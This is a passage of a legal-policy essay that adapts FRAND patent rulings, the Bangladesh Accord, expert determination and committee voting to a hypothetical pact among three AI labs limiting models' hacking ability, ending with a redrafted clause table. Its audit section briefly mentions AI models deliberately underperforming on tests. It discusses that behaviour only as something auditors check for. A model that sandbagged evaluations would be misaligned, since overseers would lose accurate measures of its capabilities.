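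Standards bodies try to prevent it by asking for a promise in advance. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, asks the owner to commit irrevocably to licensing the patent on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND, or RAND) terms. If the owner refuses, ETSI can choose another technology or stop work on that part of the standard.

The undertaking doesn't set a royalty. ETSI's guide, quoted in the UK Supreme Court's *Statement of Facts and Issues* for a case between Optis and Apple, leaves licensing terms to the companies as "commercial issues". The patent owner often makes its promise while engineers are still writing the standard. Nobody may know then whether the patent is valid or whether the finished standard will need it, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Unwired Planet International Ltd and another v Huawei Technologies (UK) Co Ltd* (2020). Any price set at that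 stage would be a guess, much like a threshold for AI hacking ability set before anyone has built the next generation of models.

A phone maker can enforce the promise even if it never joined ETSI. ETSI's policy is a contract under French law, which allows two parties to create a right for a third. American judges reach the same result by treating the maker as an intended beneficiary.

The promise also avoids the problem that defeated May & Butcher, the firm that had bought tents at prices "to be agreed". A patent owner promises to grant a licence on fair terms, rather than to agree a royalty, so a judge can still apply the promise when the talks fail.

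### Microsoft v Motorola

In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licences to its patents on Wi-Fi and on H.264, a video-compression standard. It wanted 2.25% of the price of every Xbox or Windows computer that used them, which is $4.50 on a $200 console. Microsoft sued Motorola in Washington State for breaking its promises to the two standards bodies. Motorola then asked American and German authorities to keep Microsoft's products off the market, so Microsoft moved its European distribution centre from Germany to the Netherlands.

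According to the 2015 appeal judgment (reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency), the trial judge, James Robart, thought it would be difficult or impossible to tell whether Motorola had broken its promise without knowing what a fair royalty was. After hearing 18 witnesses, he worked out what the two companies would have agreed if both had taken the promise into account. He considered what each of 26 patents added to its standard, which alternatives existed and how much the technology mattered to Microsoft. His 207-page order set a royalty of about half a cent per device for the video patents and less than 4 cents for the Wi-Fi patents. His ranges went up to about 16 cents for the video patents and 19.5 cents for the Wi-Fi patents.

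Robart had ruled that an opening offer could be higher than a fair rate, as long as the patent owner made it in good faith and a fair licence eventually followed. In 2013 a jury found that Motorola had broken its promise and awarded Microsoft $14.52 million, of which $11.49 million was for moving the distribution centre and the rest for legal costs. The appeal court upheld the award.

The jury could compare Motorola's offer with Robart's ranges, but a judge would have nothing similar to use if lab A proposed an extreme threshold. Microsoft could also prove its loss from its bills, which labs B and C could not do.

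### Unwired Planet v Huawei

Patents are national, so an English judge can ban infringement only of UK patents. Unwired Planet had acquired patents in many countries from Ericsson and wanted Huawei to take a worldwide licence. Huawei was willing to take one only for the UK. In 2017 the trial judge set worldwide terms and said he would stop Huawei from infringing the UK patents unless it accepted those terms.

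The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in 2020. Companies with patents and sales in many countries normally sign worldwide licences, and the trial judge had found that no rational business would license country by country if it could avoid it. The justices also thought that damages would be a poor substitute for a ban, because an infringer could wait for the owner to sue over each patent in each country. Unwired Planet's claim succeeded even though it had not made a fair offer before it sued. According to Taylor Wessing's *Supreme Court decision in Unwired Planet v Huawei and Conversant v Huawei* (2020), the company had shown that it would license on whatever terms the court found fair.

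The judge set the terms and left Huawei to choose between accepting them and losing UK sales of products that used the patents. Lawyers call this order a FRAND injunction.

### The rulings of 2025 and 2026

English courts have since found the calculation very difficult. Optis, which owns patents essential to 4G, asked Apple for $0.86 per device in 2017 and later for the equivalent of $1.15. Apple offered a lump sum of $35 million. Optis sued in 2019, and in 2023 the trial judge set a lump sum of $56.43 million. In 2025 the Court of Appeal replaced it with $502 million, or $0.15 per device, according to the UK Supreme Court's *Optis Cellular Technology LLC and others (Respondents) v Apple Retail UK Limited*.

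On 2 December 2026 the Supreme Court rejected both figures. The trial judge had devised his own valuation method, and the parties first learned of it from his draft judgment, according to Inquisitr's *Apple wins UK Supreme Court appeal over $502m Optis patent fee* (2026). The Court of Appeal had wrongly relied on Optis's licence with Google and wrongly held that a patent owner is entitled to the top of a range of fair rates, according to Hindustan Times' *Apple wins appeal against $502 million lump sum in UK patent dispute*. A new High Court judge must now set the rate, nearly eight years after Optis sued. The justices called rate-setting "inherently, both detailed and imprecise", but did not treat that as a reason to refuse to do it.

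Courts in different countries also disagree. WilmerHale's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026) compares three decisions on what Samsung owed the Chinese company ZTE for a patent licence, all issued within two days in the spring of 2026. The English judge started from a 2020 licence between ZTE and Apple, adjusted it upwards and reached $392 million. A court in Chongqing combined comparable licences with an estimate of ZTE's share of all 5G royalties. It put the fair range at $717 million to $787 million and approved ZTE's offer of $731 million.

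The Munich court, which did not have the ZTE–Apple licence in evidence, said it would have set $640 million. It assumed that royalties on all the cellular patents in a phone should total 8% of an average price of $170, or $13.60. It gave ZTE 5.7% of that, about $0.77 per phone, before several adjustments. WilmerHale notes that the court cited no evidence for the 8%. A judge who had to choose a hacking threshold would similarly have to rely on an assumption that nobody had tested.

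Other rulings concern what the parties must do while the rate is open. In January 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against the phone maker HMD, which had responded slowly to offers from the patent owner VoiceAge. According to National Law Review's *German Federal Court of Justice Reinforces Strict Willing Licensee Standard* (2026), a company that wants a licence must negotiate promptly and make a counteroffer even if the owner's first offer was unfair. If the owner rejects the counteroffer, the company must quickly provide security for the royalties. HMD provided less security than even its own low counteroffer required, so it could no longer use the owner's promise as a defence against a ban. Under a similar rule, Lab A would lose because of its months of silence.

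American courts are also willing to hear claims about how a party negotiated. In November 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed Samsung to pursue a claim that the Wi-Fi patent owner Wilus had broken its promise by failing to negotiate in good faith and refusing to offer fair terms, according to Mondaq's *FRAND Quarterly* (2026).

In *Acer v Nokia* (May 2026), Nokia had offered Acer and ASUS licences to its video patents at a royalty that arbitrators would set. The English High Court thought this did not satisfy Nokia's promise to grant fair licences, and ordered temporary licences at a rate midway between the two sides' positions. The Court of Appeal disagreed and put the court case on hold permanently, according to Mondaq's *The UK Court of Appeal takes a step towards arbitration*. It also made Nokia remove a term that could have forced Acer and ASUS to arbitrate over their own patents too.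 A company can therefore keep an open-ended promise by offering a fair way to settle the open term. If lab A had answered its rivals' proposals by offering to accept an independent expert's rate, labs B and C would have had little reason to complain.

The temporary licences would be harder to copy. Lab B proposed 10% and lab C proposed 40%, so the midpoint is 25%, which is what lab A's model scored. If lab A had replied with 90%, it could have pulled the midpoint up. Patent courts can tolerate this because a later judgment can correct the royalties with a refund or a further payment, but a training run can't be undone.

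In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court decided *Tesla v InterDigital and Avanci* (8 New Square, 2026). WilmerHale reports that companies seeking licences can now bring FRAND claims against patent pools, which license many owners' patents together. This suggests that companies don't necessarily escape an open-ended promise by acting through a joint body, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

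### The Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh

On 24 April 2013 Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a legally binding five-year agreement, with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. Walmart and Gap stayed out, partly because they objected to the legal liability, and helped set up a rival scheme that gave unions no comparable right to sue.

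When the brands signed, nobody had inspected most of the buildings, so the Accord set up a way to decide on repairs instead of listing them. Brands and unions had equal numbers of seats on a steering committee, chaired by a representative of the International Labour Organization. The committee appointed a chief safety inspector who could not work for any brand, union or factory at the same time. Engineers directed by the inspector examined each factory against recognised safety standards. The factory then had to make the repairs it needed, such as stronger columns, fire doors or new wiring, under a plan with deadlines.

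The brands had two main duties. They had to require their suppliers to carry out the repairs, and they had to stop buying from any factory that still refused after warnings. They also had to negotiate prices and other terms that let the factories afford the work. A brand could instead lend the money, invest jointly with the factory owner or pay for the repairs itself.

That duty to negotiate is much easier to enforce than the family's promise in *Salem v Salem*, because an arbitrator under the Accord could check the factory's accounts to see whether the brand's orders left enough money for the repairs the inspector had listed.

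Disputes went first to the steering committee, which had 21 days to decide by majority vote. Either side could then take the dispute to binding arbitration. The winner could enforce the award in the courts of the brand's home country under the New York Convention, an arbitration treaty that most countries have joined.

### The unions' two claims

In 2016 IndustriALL and UNI brought claims against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The unions alleged that the brands had not made their suppliers finish repairs on time and had not negotiated terms that made the repairs affordable. The arbitrators kept the brands' names confidential.

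The brands argued that the claims were inadmissible because the steering committee had never decided the disputes, as the Accord required before any arbitration. The arbitrators rejected this objection in September 2017. The unions had taken their complaints to the committee, and its failure to reach a decision did not prevent arbitration. Otherwise, because the committee had equal numbers on each side, the brands' representatives could have protected any brand from arbitration by voting together.

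Both brands settled before a full hearing, the first in December 2017 on confidential terms. In January 2018 the second agreed to pay $2.3 million, of which $2 million was for repairs at more than 150 factories and $300,000 was for a union fund that supports workers in supply chains. The repair money comes to at most about $13,000 a factory, which would cover little of the work in a multi-storey building. Because of the settlements, the arbitrators never ruled on what "financially feasible" required. The claims do show that a brand will pay to avoid a ruling on an open term.

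The repairs are better evidence that the scheme worked. By the time the first Accord expired in 2018, factories had fixed more than four-fifths of the problems that the first inspections found, though often years behind schedule. It is hard to tell how much the threat of arbitration contributed to the repairs, because factory owners also risked losing their customers.

Many repairs were unfinished, so brands and unions signed a second agreement to run for three years from June 2018. Factory owners and the Bangladeshi government wanted local control of the inspections. After a dispute in the Bangladeshi courts, a new body took them over in 2020, with factory owners, brands and unions on its board. In 2021 the brands and unions signed an International Accord, which kept the binding arbitration and allowed them to extend the scheme to other countries. They extended it to Pakistan in 2023. A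 further agreement that November was to last three years and then renew automatically for three more. As the 2020 handover shows, inspectors who answer to a foreign committee can lose their authority when the host government objects, and the US or Chinese government could object to outside inspectors in its own country's AI labs.

### What carries over to AI thresholds

| What made the open term enforceable | Patent licences | Bangladesh Accord | Labs A, B and C |
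|---|---|---|---|
| A purpose to guide the decision | Fair pay for owners and access for makers | Factories that meet safety standards | Only in version 2 |
| Evidence to compare with | Licences that other companies have signed | Building codes and engineering calculations | Neither, so far |
| Someone to decide | Courts, sometimes arbitrators | Inspector, committee and arbitrators | Only in version 3 |
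| A claimant with a reason to sue | Makers and patent owners | Unions whose members work in the factories | Rival labs |
| A cost of having no deal | A ban on the maker's products | Loss of the factory's customers | None for lab A |

The bottom row of the table matters most. A phone maker without a licence is infringing patents, so it needs a deal to stay in the market. Lab A needs no permission from its rivals to train a model, and it can carry on until a threshold is agreed. A court could give labs B and C an order like the one against Huawei only if the pact itself forbade something in the meantime, as a temporary 20% limit would.

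ETSI's policy has two competing aims, fair rewards for patent owners and access for makers. Neither produces a number, but together they rule out extreme results. The criterion in version 2 gives more guidance than these aims do. The non-discrimination part of FRAND would also be useful. Taylor Wessing explains that the royalty should not depend on the characteristics of the individual licensee. Under a similar rule, lab A could not ask for a more lenient threshold on the grounds that it had the strongest model.

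A promise of a "fair and reasonable" hacking threshold would copy the wording of FRAND (fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory) patent licensing, but judges would lack the comparable licences that courts use to set FRAND royalties. Even with those licences, English courts reached figures for the same Optis patents that differed by a factor of nine. Later judges might have something to compare if experts set thresholds under many separate pacts and published their decisions, but those decisions would take years to build up.

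The Bangladeshi inspectors needed no comparable deals because an engineer can calculate whether a column will carry the floors above it. An AI inspector can similarly check whether a model under test can reach the internet, or whether an employee could copy its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) unnoticed. The inspector can then order lab A to close a particular gap within 14 days and not to resume training until it has done so. Lab A would struggle to argue that this order was too vague to enforce. A pact that lets an inspector order repairs is therefore more promising than one that relies on a judge to set a number. But AI inspectors have no equivalent of a building code for how often a model may succeed at hacking, so they would still need a criterion for that.

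AISI and security firms such as Irregular already test frontier models, but they have no authority over the developers. The Accord's committee appointed one chief inspector for everyone, whereas under the White House milestones each company hires its own external auditor and can look for a lenient one. Labs could copy the Accord's appointment process, but they would be giving up more than the brands did, because they would be letting inspectors into their own buildings rather than other companies' buildings.

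The closest AI equivalent of a clothing brand may be a large customer. If banks, hospitals and government departments promised to buy only from developers that carried out an inspector's instructions, the developers would have the same reason to comply as the factories had. The customers' joint refusal to buy might amount to a boycott under competition law.

Slow enforcement is a problem in both cases. The unions' claims took about eighteen months from the first filing to the last settlement, and the Optis litigation has already taken far longer, but lab A's training run may last only a few months. The Accord worked despite the delay because factories had to start repairs as soon as they had a plan, without waiting for an arbitrator. An AI inspector's instructions would also have to take effect before any arbitration.

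Patent litigants sue because hundreds of millions of dollars are at stake. Labs B and C also have money at stake, but a claim would expose their own conduct to scrutiny, and each knows that its next model might exceed the threshold. Competitors can easily reach an understanding that nobody will enforce the pact. Under the 2013 Accord, the unions brought the claims, and no brand is known to have brought one against another.

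The AI pacts of 2026 have no party in the unions' position. An association of lab employees or a safety charity could take that position by signing the pact or by being named as a beneficiary, as phone makers are under ETSI's policy. Because such a claimant would have lost no customers, it might recover little for itself. The second brand's settlement suggests a better remedy, because most of its money went to the factories. An AI pact could require a developer in breach to pay for audits, security work or the repair of systems that its model had damaged.

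## How to draft a clause that works when talks fail

Talks can collapse even when both sides have good reasons to want a deal. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the two companies had reached the contracts stage of their plan when they dropped it. A drafter should assume that talks on a threshold will also fail, and specify what applies if the deadline passes without agreement. Commercial lawyers have several well-tried methods for this. Using an established method is an advantage because, as O'Keefe warns, the more unusual a legal tool is, the harder it is to predict how a court will treat it.

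### A default number

The labs could write a default number into the pact now: "The limit is 10% unless all three labs agree in writing on another rate." A judge would then have no gap to fill. The default would also give lab A a reason to negotiate. Under the bare promise, it could ignore its rivals and keep training its 25% model, but with the default it would be held to 10% unless it persuaded them to accept a higher limit. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued similarly in 1989 that when courts supply a missing term, choosing one the better-informed party dislikes gives that party a reason to disclose what it knows.

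The labs may find it as hard to agree on the default as on the final number. Agreement should be somewhat easier at signing, because nobody knows then who will be ahead in 2027, and a lab that thinks 10% is too strict risks only a few months of inconvenience.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on a related set of thresholds, based on computing power. These would apply to Microsoft's models if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) before OpenAI had declared that AGI existed. Microsoft (2025) described the thresholds as significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time, but did not publish the figures. A threshold far above current models is easy to agree on because it doesn't restrict anyone yet, but for the same reason it has little effect until models get close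 to it.

Defaults also go out of date. Hacking scores rise so quickly that, a year after signing, every new model might exceed a limit that looked reasonable at the time. The pact therefore needs a way to replace the default even if the parties cannot agree on a new one.

### A stated criterion

Version 2 of the labs' clause had a criterion, but its wording was so loose that engineers could arrive at any figure from 5% to 30%. The labs could replace "reliably" with "in more than one attempt in 20" and "ordinary defences" with "a network that holds a Cyber Essentials Plus certificate". Companies get this certificate under a UK government-backed scheme after a hands-on technical check.

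If models learn to recognise the agreed test, the labs can switch to another one and keep the same criterion. But a breach of the criterion alone is hard to prove, so the criterion is more useful as an instruction to whoever will set a numerical threshold.

Drafters should avoid words about a party's state of mind. OpenAI's 2026 contract with the US Department of War, as amended, provides that the company's system "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns in *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026) that "intentionally" may defeat the prohibition, because the parties could argue about whether surveillance was the purpose of a task or a by-product. A promise that no lab will "knowingly" train a model above the limit would be worse, because a lab could avoid knowing by not testing the model.

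### Expert determination

An expert clause has to specify who appoints the expert, what question the expert must answer and by when, and that the answer binds the parties. English courts then interfere very little. In *Jones v Sherwood* (1992), part of a company's price depended on its sales. The Court of Appeal refused to reopen the accountants' figures because, even if the accountants had made a mistake, they had answered the question the parties had asked.

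An expert who answers a different question gets no such protection. In *Veba Oil v Petrotrade* (2001), the parties to a sale of gasoil had named a method for measuring its density, and the inspector used a newer, more accurate one. The Court of Appeal held that the result did not bind them, without asking whether the change of method mattered. An expert who swapped the labs' hacking test for a better one would run the same risk, so the clause should either expressly allow the swap or forbid it.

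Experts are quick and can work in private. But few people both understand frontier models well and have never worked for a lab, so the clause has to define a disqualifying conflict of interest. An expert's decision is also harder to enforce abroad than an arbitrator's award, because the New York Convention doesn't cover it.

Microsoft and OpenAI chose a panel of experts to decide whether AGI had arrived, a vague threshold on which some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had depended since 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the companies' attempts to make that threshold testable. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The Information reported in 2024 that, under a later agreement, AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI had systems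 capable of earning its first investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft added a requirement that an independent panel verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Verification would end both OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. The research rights would end in 2030 even without a verdict.

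The panel appears to no longer exist. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement so that the payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft did not mention the panel, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that the AGI clause is gone, and Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer a panel. Its apparent removal is weak evidence against expert panels, because OpenAI's plan to sell through Amazon's cloud reportedly prompted the renegotiation, and the companies never announced a verdict from the panel.

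A safety pact should differ from the published terms in two ways. Only OpenAI could start the process, by declaring AGI, which was workable because a positive verdict would have saved it money. A lab whose model has crossed a safety threshold gains by staying quiet, so its rivals and the auditor must be able to start the process too. The companies also ended up replacing the experts' verdict with dates. Labs in a safety pact can't do that, because a date doesn't measure danger, but they can use a date to decide when the talks are over.

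### Arbitration

Arbitrators hear both sides, give reasons and can decide whether someone broke the pact as well as what the limit should be. But arbitration is slower and often takes a year or more.

The clause must give the arbitrators express power to set the limit. The arbitration clause in May & Butcher covered disputes "with reference to or arising out of this agreement", but the House of Lords thought there was no agreement for a dispute to arise from until the parties had fixed the price.

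The labs could borrow a form of arbitration from American baseball, in which the club and the player each name a salary and the arbitrators must choose one of the two. This encourages each side to be moderate, because an extreme figure is likely to lose. If lab B filed 10%, lab C filed 40% and lab A filed nothing, the arbitrators would choose between 10% and 40%, and lab A would have given up its say. The method needs a criterion even more than ordinary arbitration does, because without one the arbitrators can't tell which figure is extreme.

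### One party decides, within limits

A contract can let one side fix an open term. Under section 315 of the German Civil Code, that side must normally decide at its reasonable discretion, and its decision binds the other side only if it is equitable. If the decision is inequitable or comes too late, a court makes it instead. German courts have reviewed gas suppliers' price rises this way, and the supplier has to show that its increase was fair. Under section 316, if the contract does not say how much one side must pay for what it gets, the side owed the payment normally decides the amount.

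Section 317 extends the idea to outsiders. If the parties appoint several, they must normally all agree, but if they are setting a sum and choose different figures, the average applies. If that rule were applied by analogy to a hacking threshold, experts who chose 5%, 10% and 30% would produce a limit of 15%. One extreme expert can move an average a long way, so the labs should specify the middle figure instead, which here is 10%.

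Under section 319 of the German Civil Code, if an outside expert's decision is obviously inequitable or never comes, a court decides instead. But if the contract lets the expert decide entirely as they please and they fail to decide, the contract is void. Labs choosing German law should therefore avoid giving their expert "absolute discretion".

English judges intervene less. They review whether a party decided honestly and rationally, and they won't usually substitute a number they think is better. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), an engineer had disappeared at sea, and his contract let his employer decide whether he had killed himself. The employer concluded that he had and refused his widow a death benefit. The UK Supreme Court set that decision aside, by three votes to two, because the employer had not properly weighed how unlikely suicide was.

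None of the three labs should have this power, since each would set a limit just above its own model. A signatory with no model of its own, such as an insurer or a safety charity, could reasonably have it.

### A committee vote

A credit default swap is rather like insurance. It pays out if a named borrower has a "credit event", such as failing to pay its debts. Buyers and sellers often disagree about whether a credit event has happened, and since 2009 the market has left that decision to the Determinations Committees, on which banks and investment firms sit. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers, need one answer for the whole industry to handle these swaps, according to *Strengthening DC Governance* (2025) by ISDA, the derivatives trade association.

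The committee needs 80% of the votes to decide a question. If it falls short, the question goes to outside reviewers, so a deadlock still leads to a decision. GlobalCapital's *ISDA overhaul is grounds for dancing in the street* describes this happening over the Portuguese bank Novo Banco, when members could not reach 80% on whether government intervention had triggered the swaps.

The same voting rule would be useless on a committee of only labs A, B and C. Two votes out of three is 67%, so an 80% rule would require all three and recreate the agreement to agree. With four independent members added, six of the seven would have to vote in favour, so one lab could no longer block a decision, but two could. If five votes were enough, the labs could block a decision on their own only if all three voted against it.

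Members of credit derivatives determinations committees may also trade the swaps they rule on. According to Mayer Brown's *Comprehensive Review Of The Functioning Of Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees* (2024), the market mostly supported reforms to reduce conflicts of interest. ISDA then proposed a separate governance committee to control the rules. Under the proposal in ISDA's *CDS Governance Committee Public Consultation* (2025), rule changes would need an 80% vote after public comment, and each question would be decided under the rules in force when a committee accepted it.

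In March, the Credit Derivatives Determinations Committees (2026) proposed further changes to address other weaknesses that a safety pact would share. A question now lapses unless at least one voting member agrees within two business days to take it up. Under the proposal, certain questions about widely traded borrowers would go forward automatically. The committees would also normally publish the main reasons for each decision, which would help later decision-makers compare cases.

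Another proposal would instead let a committee change some rules for a question it was already considering, including when it thought the change was in the market's general interest. This would require a supermajority of members and usually a week of public comment. A pact between labs should not allow such changes, because the lab closest to the limit would always have a reason to ask for one.

### Adopting an outside body's rules

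The labs could promise to obey whatever threshold a named body publishes, including later versions. Individual US brokers make a similar promise when they register with FINRA. They sign a form agreeing to follow its rules, including later changes, so nobody has to renegotiate when FINRA updates a rule.

Members accept this partly because FINRA can't rewrite the rules alone. It files proposed changes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which publishes them for comment and has to approve most of them. FINRA can also discipline a firm for what it did before it resigned, if FINRA files the complaint within two years.

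The planned standards body for frontier AI would copy this model without a government supervisor, so its members would need some other check on amendments. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading US labs of forming a "cartel" and said the dispute was about who writes the rules, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). A standards body can also publish nothing or close, so the clause should keep a default limit in force until the first standard appears and name a successor to the body.

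### Fixed and moving references

When a contract refers to an outside rule, the drafter has to choose between the rule as it stands at signing (a fixed reference) and the rule as it stands when it is applied (a moving reference). OpenAI's contract with the Department of War leaves this choice unclear.

The wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lets the department use the system for "all lawful purposes", but says the system will not independently direct autonomous weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons with its date, 25 January 2023. OpenAI told the public that the contract refers to these laws and policies "as they exist today", so that the contract's limits would hold even if the government later relaxed its rules.

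Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue that "lawful" means lawful at the time of use. They rely partly on *Louisville & Nashville Railroad v Mottley* (1911), in which a couple accepted free lifetime rail passes to settle an injury claim, then lost them when Congress banned free passes. They also cite *United States v Winstar* (1996), in which the Supreme Court read savings banks' promise to comply with "all applicable statutes" as covering future statutes. Lawyers who want to freeze the law use an express "freezing clause", and the published contract text doesn't contain one.

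Their reading of "all lawful purposes" is persuasive, but *Mottley* supports their argument less than they suggest. The case bars enforcement of a promise that a later law forbids. If the Pentagon relaxed its policy, keeping to the stricter old one would still be legal, so *Mottley* would not prevent OpenAI from holding the department to it. In *Winstar*, the government was held liable for breaking its contracts even though Congress was free to change the law. OpenAI's main difficulty is the contract's wording. The dated directive appears in a sentence about testing, whereas the limit on autonomous weapons depends on "Department policy" with no date. A court could infer that the parties knew how to tie a clause to the policy in force on a particular date and chose not to do so for autonomous weapons.

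Tillipman points out that outsiders can't assess the claimed freeze without the full contract. She also thinks who interprets the rules matters more than their date. The Pentagon decides in the moment what is lawful, and a contractor that disagrees usually waits months or years for a ruling, which is mostly about money.

The dispute soon became practical. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. If the directive were loosened, OpenAI's contract would loosen with it according to Howard and Versweyveld, but OpenAI says nothing under the contract would change.

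A threshold pact can avoid the problem by stating which version of a cited document applies. "As published on 1 January 2027, whether or not later amended" fixes the rule, and "as amended from time to time" lets it change. A fixed reference protects the signatories against later weakening but may tie them to a test that every model passes. A moving reference stays current but gives control of the pact to whoever can amend the document. If one party can amend it, the other has very little protection. The labs could combine the two by accepting all amendments except those that would raise the limit, which would need everyone's written consent.

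### Deadlines, standstill and audits

The family in *Salem v Salem* and the mining company in *Astor* both argued about what a missed date meant. The labs should write that the talks end on 30 June and the expert process starts the next day, unless all three agree in writing to extend them. Every later step also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens if somebody misses it.

A standstill keeps the parties where they are until the question is settled. It should apply to a specific model with a specific score, because a judge can turn that directly into an injunction. It should also forbid selling the model or using it internally to build the next one. But if the standstill has no end date, labs B and C gain from every week of delay. Lab A should therefore be released from part of the standstill if the auditor misses the reporting deadline.

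Audit rights provide the evidence needed to enforce the clause. A lab that tests its own models can rerun a test until it gets a result it likes. An outside auditor should therefore run the test, and the first complete result should count. The auditor needs training logs, notice of large training runs and enough access to check for deliberate underperformance. To comply with competition law, the auditor should tell rival labs only whether a model is over the limit.

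### Payments for breach

The leading English case on agreed sums is *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). Talal El Makdessi sold control of a large Middle Eastern advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke that promise, he stood to lose up to about $44 million of the price under the contract. The UK Supreme Court upheld this term because the buyer had a legitimate interest in protecting the goodwill it had paid for, and because expert lawyers had advised both sides in the negotiations.

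The court decided a second case alongside it that helps labs B and C more. Barry Beavis overstayed the two-hour limit in a shopping centre's car park by 56 minutes and refused to pay an £85 charge. The company that ran the car park had lost nothing by his overstay, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces free, and £85 was not out of proportion to that interest. Labs B and C could defend a fixed payment without showing lost customers, if the pact records why each lab wants a common limit.

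The sums payable should rise with the seriousness of the breach. Judges have long been suspicious of a single large sum that applies to trivial and serious breaches alike, and missing a meeting is much less serious than continuing to train during a standstill. A bank guarantee makes the money easier to collect.

### Leaving, returning and those who stay

OpenAI said it could terminate its contract with the government if the government breached it. Tillipman replies that by then the forbidden use has already happened. In a pact between labs, termination is counterproductive because it frees the lab that the others want to restrain. The other labs should be able to suspend the breaching lab's benefits, such as access to shared security reports, and still enforce its duties.

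A pact also needs a normal exit procedure, since few companies will sign a permanent limit. The notice period should be longer than a typical training run, and no lab should be able to leave while a model is under audit. FINRA can bring complaints against former members for two years after they leave, which is a good model for handling old breaches. Before rejoining, a lab should accept the current limit and have its newest model tested.

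If the pact ends for everyone when one lab leaves, any lab can destroy it. If it continues among the rest, their restraint may benefit the leader. The clause can instead require the remaining labs to stay for a fixed period and then let each choose whether to leave, which gives them time to bring back the lab that left.

### Governing law and forum

English law suits a pact that relies on an expert and fixed payments. Delaware law is better for one that relies on a duty to negotiate, because a party that acts in bad faith can owe far more there. German law helps most when the pact gives someone discretion, because a court will decide if that person doesn't.

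Arbitration in London would give the labs an award that American courts must normally enforce under the New York Convention. Appointing arbitrators takes weeks or months, so the clause should also let the labs ask any competent court for a temporary order. The most useful court may be the one closest to the computers, because it can act quickly against the people who run them.

### The labs' clause, redrafted

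The numbers and dates here are invented. The labs sign on 1 January 2027.

| Clause | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|
| **1. Limit.** A model is over the limit if it succeeds in more than 5 of 50 tries of the agreed test. This applies from signing until a new limit replaces it. | No threshold when talks fail; arguments over percentages from a handful of tries |
| **2. Criterion.** A new limit must be low enough that a model within it could not, without human help, break into more than 1 in 20 networks that meet the Cyber Essentials Plus requirements in force at signing. | An expert with no guidance; a standard of defence that shifts |
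| **3. Talks.** Each lab will send a proposed limit to a neutral secretary by 1 April 2027 and attend a meeting every two weeks until 30 June, with outside competition lawyers present. | Silence; disputed minutes; loose talk about training plans |
| **4. Expert.** If the labs have not agreed in writing by 30 June, the talks end. Within 14 days the president of body X, or failing that of body Y, will appoint an expert whom no lab has paid in three years. Within 45 days the expert will set a binding limit between 2 and 10 successes in 50. If no decision comes in time, the existing limit stays. | Endless talks; a refusal to appoint; a captured or extreme expert; a missing decision |
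| **5. Standstill.** A lab will stop training a model within 24 hours of its going over the limit. Until the auditor clears the model, the lab will not train, release or transfer it, or use it in research. | Training during a dispute; sale to an outsider; secret internal use |
| **6. Audit.** Body X will choose one auditor for all three labs. The auditor will test each model every 30 days during training, and the first complete result counts. It will tell the other labs only whether a model is over the limit. Within 30 days of a model's going over, it will clear the model or list the repairs needed. If it does neither, the lab may resume training but nothing else. | Choosing a lenient auditor; retesting until the model passes; leaked results; an audit that never ends |
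| **7. Payment.** A lab will pay $30 million for each week it breaches line 5 and $1 million for each meeting or proposal it misses under line 3. The money goes to a fund for repairing hospital computer systems, whose trustees may claim it. Each lab will keep a $240 million bank guarantee. | Loss that nobody can prove; rivals who prefer not to sue; an unpaid award |
| **8. Exit.** A lab may leave on 180 days' notice, unless it has a model over the limit that the auditor has not cleared. It stays liable for earlier breaches for two years. It may rejoin after paying its debts and having its newest model tested. | Escape in the middle of a breach; a lab that returns only when it suits it |
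| **9. Remaining labs.** If one lab leaves, the others stay in for 90 days. Either may then leave on 14 days' notice. | Sudden collapse; a lasting limit on everyone except the leader |
| **10. Law.** English law applies. Three arbitrators in London decide disputes, and any competent court may make temporary orders. If one line is invalid, the rest stand. | Fights over forum; waiting for a tribunal; one bad term ending the pact |

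Lab A's model succeeds in about 25% of tries. In a run of 50 tries, it would stay within the default limit less than 1% of the time, so lab A would almost certainly have to stop. A model with a true rate of 5% would exceed the limit by chance in about 4% of runs and then face an unnecessary audit.

If lab A ignored its rivals' proposals, it would pay for each missed meeting and the limit would not change. The expert would decide by 28 August. Lab A's model would fail even the most lenient limit allowed, 10 in 50, about three times in four.

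Lab A might refuse to sign line 4 if it expected to be far ahead by then. The payments would not deter a lab that valued an eight-week lead at much more than $240 million, so labs B and C would still need a court order under line 5. Lab A could also raise competition law as a defense.

### Judging someone else's clause

A reader can test a published pact with these questions, starting with the first, because a clause that fails that question is probably an agreement to agree.

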